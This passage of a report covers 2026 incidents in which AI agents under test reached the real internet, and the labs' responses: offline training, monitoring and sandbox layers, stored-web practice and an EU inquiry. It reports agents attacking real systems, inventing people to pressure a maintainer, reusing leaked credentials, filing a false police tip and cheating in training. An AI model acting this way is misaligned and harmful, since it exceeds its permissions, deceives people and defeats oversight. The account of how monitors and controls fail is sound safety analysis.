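| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

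In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but notes that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

The rates in the table are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed.

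AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack, but did not specify what they could do on the open internet.

### Whether the tests or the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Good evidence supports this view. Two companies' models attacked real websites in Irregular's tests after the same kind of mistake. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce how often it compromised infrastructure during OpenAI's hacking test by more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current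 monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

In both companies' incidents, the models also seem to have been working on their assigned tasks rather than on plans of their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, in which the victim reported the break-in first.

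The faulty test explains only part of what the models did. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but it did not stop. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and this mistake helped to cause a real attack. Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when Karpathy couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. A model whose training text ends well before it goes into use may take the real date as a sign that something is fake.

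Anthropic's prototype, the newest of its three models, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. The company takes this as a hopeful sign but points out that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Some of OpenAI's other agents read the message board and refused to join in, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." In AISI's test, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

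Training can also teach such behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Some of the cheating earned high scores, which made the model more likely to cheat again.

In a later assessment, Anthropic put more weight on the models' conduct. It named two recurring problems. One was "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, broad access for an independent investigation.

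The models reached real systems because of faulty set-ups, but their own conduct explains most of what they did there. A developer can't rely on the set-up alone, because people will keep making configuration mistakes, and it can't yet rely on the models to behave well. Cutting the internet connection limits the damage from both problems while the developer works on them, provided someone checks that it really is cut.

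### Anthropic's decision of October 9

Anthropic's review also found that, outside the hacking tests, Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, submitted other forms without permission, and got around access restrictions on government websites, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In many of these cases, Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible, and the same may be true of many tasks in OpenAI's hacking test.

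The company had already cut internet access for its riskiest hacking tests. On October 9, it extended the cut to all its internal evaluations, until it can confirm that its monitoring and security stop this kind of behaviour. But Southern reports that Claude had also behaved this way when staff were using it for their own work, which the restriction on evaluations doesn't cover.

### OpenAI's two pauses and its decision of October 23

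After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three kinds of safeguard: training that makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring that catches them, and security that limits what a model can reach.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

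OpenAI put stronger sandboxes around any code a model writes, removed some services that sandboxes had shared, and added network controls. It designed the controls so that breaking through one would not be enough to get online. In July, the agents had got through by using several flaws in turn. Layers of security help most when they fail independently. If two layers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, both fail together once in 10,000 times, but a mistake that affects both removes most of that benefit.

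On September 20, a configuration error gave a model limited access to the web. OpenAI suspended its main training work and resumed it on October 1. Kitson links the suspension to that error in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). Europa Press links a pause in training to a series of incidents, including the hacking of American government websites and mass visits to a United Nations site, so the September access was probably not the only reason.

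OpenAI announced on October 23 that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now practise on stored, indexed web pages. The company intends to keep the restriction until it has stronger security.

OpenAI tested its barriers by telling its most capable models, including the unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to break through and get online. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens, comparable to the training corpus of talkie, the 1930 model. The exercise exposed weaknesses, and OpenAI contributed fixes to the affected open-source projects.

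Kitson reports that OpenAI's monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security. That is encouraging but proves less than it seems to. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent attempts, the share it misses could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because

(1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 0.05,

which means that a monitor with that failure rate would have a perfect record about one time in twenty. After 300 attempts, the true rate could still be 1%. In the exercise, OpenAI knew that the models were trying to get out. In ordinary training, nobody would count an attempt that the monitor missed. OpenAI accepts that more capable models may find weaknesses that nobody knows about yet.

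### What is offline and what is not

Neither decision affects pretraining, which never needed a connection. The changes apply to the stages in which a model acts:

| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Needs no live web | Needs no live web |
| Reinforcement learning | Not part of the October decision | Stored pages for the most advanced models |
| Internal tests | No live internet | Some still use outside connections |
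| Hacking tests by outside partners | Offline by default, with exceptions | Under review since August |
| Use by customers | Can search the live web | Can search the live web |

Both companies describe logical isolation rather than an air gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls for hacking tests to run in a sandbox with no internet access, where the only outside connection leads to the model. The model runs on processors elsewhere, sends commands to the sandbox over that connection, and receives the results the same way. Staff should check the configuration before every test, which would have caught the mistake in Irregular's tests.

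OpenAI considers complete isolation unworkable for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections. It therefore depends on software controls, which a configuration error can undo, as one did in September. The controls also make the weights somewhat harder to steal, but neither company cut the connection for that reason.

### Practising on stored pages

A stored web gives the model something to search without letting it contact anyone. A practice task might go like this:

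1. The model writes a search query.
2. Software looks up the words in an index, which lists the stored pages that contain each word, and returns the best matches.
3. The model chooses a page, and the software reads it from disk. If the page isn't there, the model gets an error message.
4. When the model gives its answer, software scores it, and training adjusts the weights.

The snapshot can be the same kind used in pretraining, but here the model chooses what to read. That was a problem with Prometheus because its requests would have left the room. With stored pages, the requests go only to the developer's own disk.

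With stored pages, every attempt at a task can draw on the same material, so a difference in score is more likely to come from what the model did. The developer can also search the pages before training starts and remove any that give away the answers. In July, OpenAI's agents got online and found a paper about their test and its published code, which a stored copy could also contain.

Hidden instructions planted in a web page for AI systems still work when a model reads the page from a disk, although a model that obeys them can do much less harm if it can't send anything out.

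### What the models lose

Stored pages go out of date. On the German university sites that Paris, Paris and Baumann studied, 27% of addresses turned over each year. At that rate, a copy six months old would still match

0.73^0.5 = 0.85

of the addresses, so about 15% would have changed. That hardly matters for practice in reading and comparing sources. It matters more for practice in finding this week's news, but a developer can partly deal with this by treating the day the copy was saved as today.

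Missing pages are probably a bigger problem. Suppose the copy holds 90% of the pages a model might want, and a research task requires ten of them. If the gaps are random, the model will find all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Developers can write tasks that need only the pages they have, or save every page that an earlier model opened on the live web. But a better model may look for pages that the earlier one never opened, and some of those may be missing.

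Some tasks can't be done on stored pages. A model can't buy a ticket from a saved booking page, and a saved form won't respond when the model fills it in. Developers can build mock websites for these tasks, but each one takes work and covers only the responses its builder thought of. A mock police website, though, would have recorded Claude's false tip without sending it to the police, so the developer would still have learned of the problem.

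For hacking tests, the loss of realism is more serious, because companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. AISI had allowed internet access to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker has. A model that can't download its usual tools may score lower and look safer than it is. AISI will still allow internet access, but staff will now have to justify each use, and it is building finer controls over what an agent can reach.

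Training only on stored pages may also leave a model unprepared for live sites, which can change or block it. The model may also learn that nothing it does on a website has consequences. Mythos 5 went wrong by treating the real internet as a simulation, an assumption that would always be correct during training on a stored web. It is not known whether models carry this habit over to real websites. Developers could reduce the risk by scoring the model's behaviour on mock sites as if the sites were real.

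The loss therefore depends heavily on what the model is for. A model that mostly reads and answers questions should lose little, but one that books, buys or fills in forms loses much of its most relevant practice. The alternative has drawbacks too. OpenAI's two pauses lasted nearly a month in total, and the company says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

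### The European Commission's inquiry

The incidents may lead to the first cases under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this possibility on October 14. Three days later, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described an inquiry into both companies by the European Commission's AI Office, and a disagreement among lawyers about the scope of the AI Act. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers models under test. If so, the Act would not apply to the tests in which these incidents happened. The argument is probably strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to put on the market. But that model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a model can be dangerous even if it is kept internal.

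Timing may also matter. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened before that date, and the September access at OpenAI happened after it.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month. The decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).
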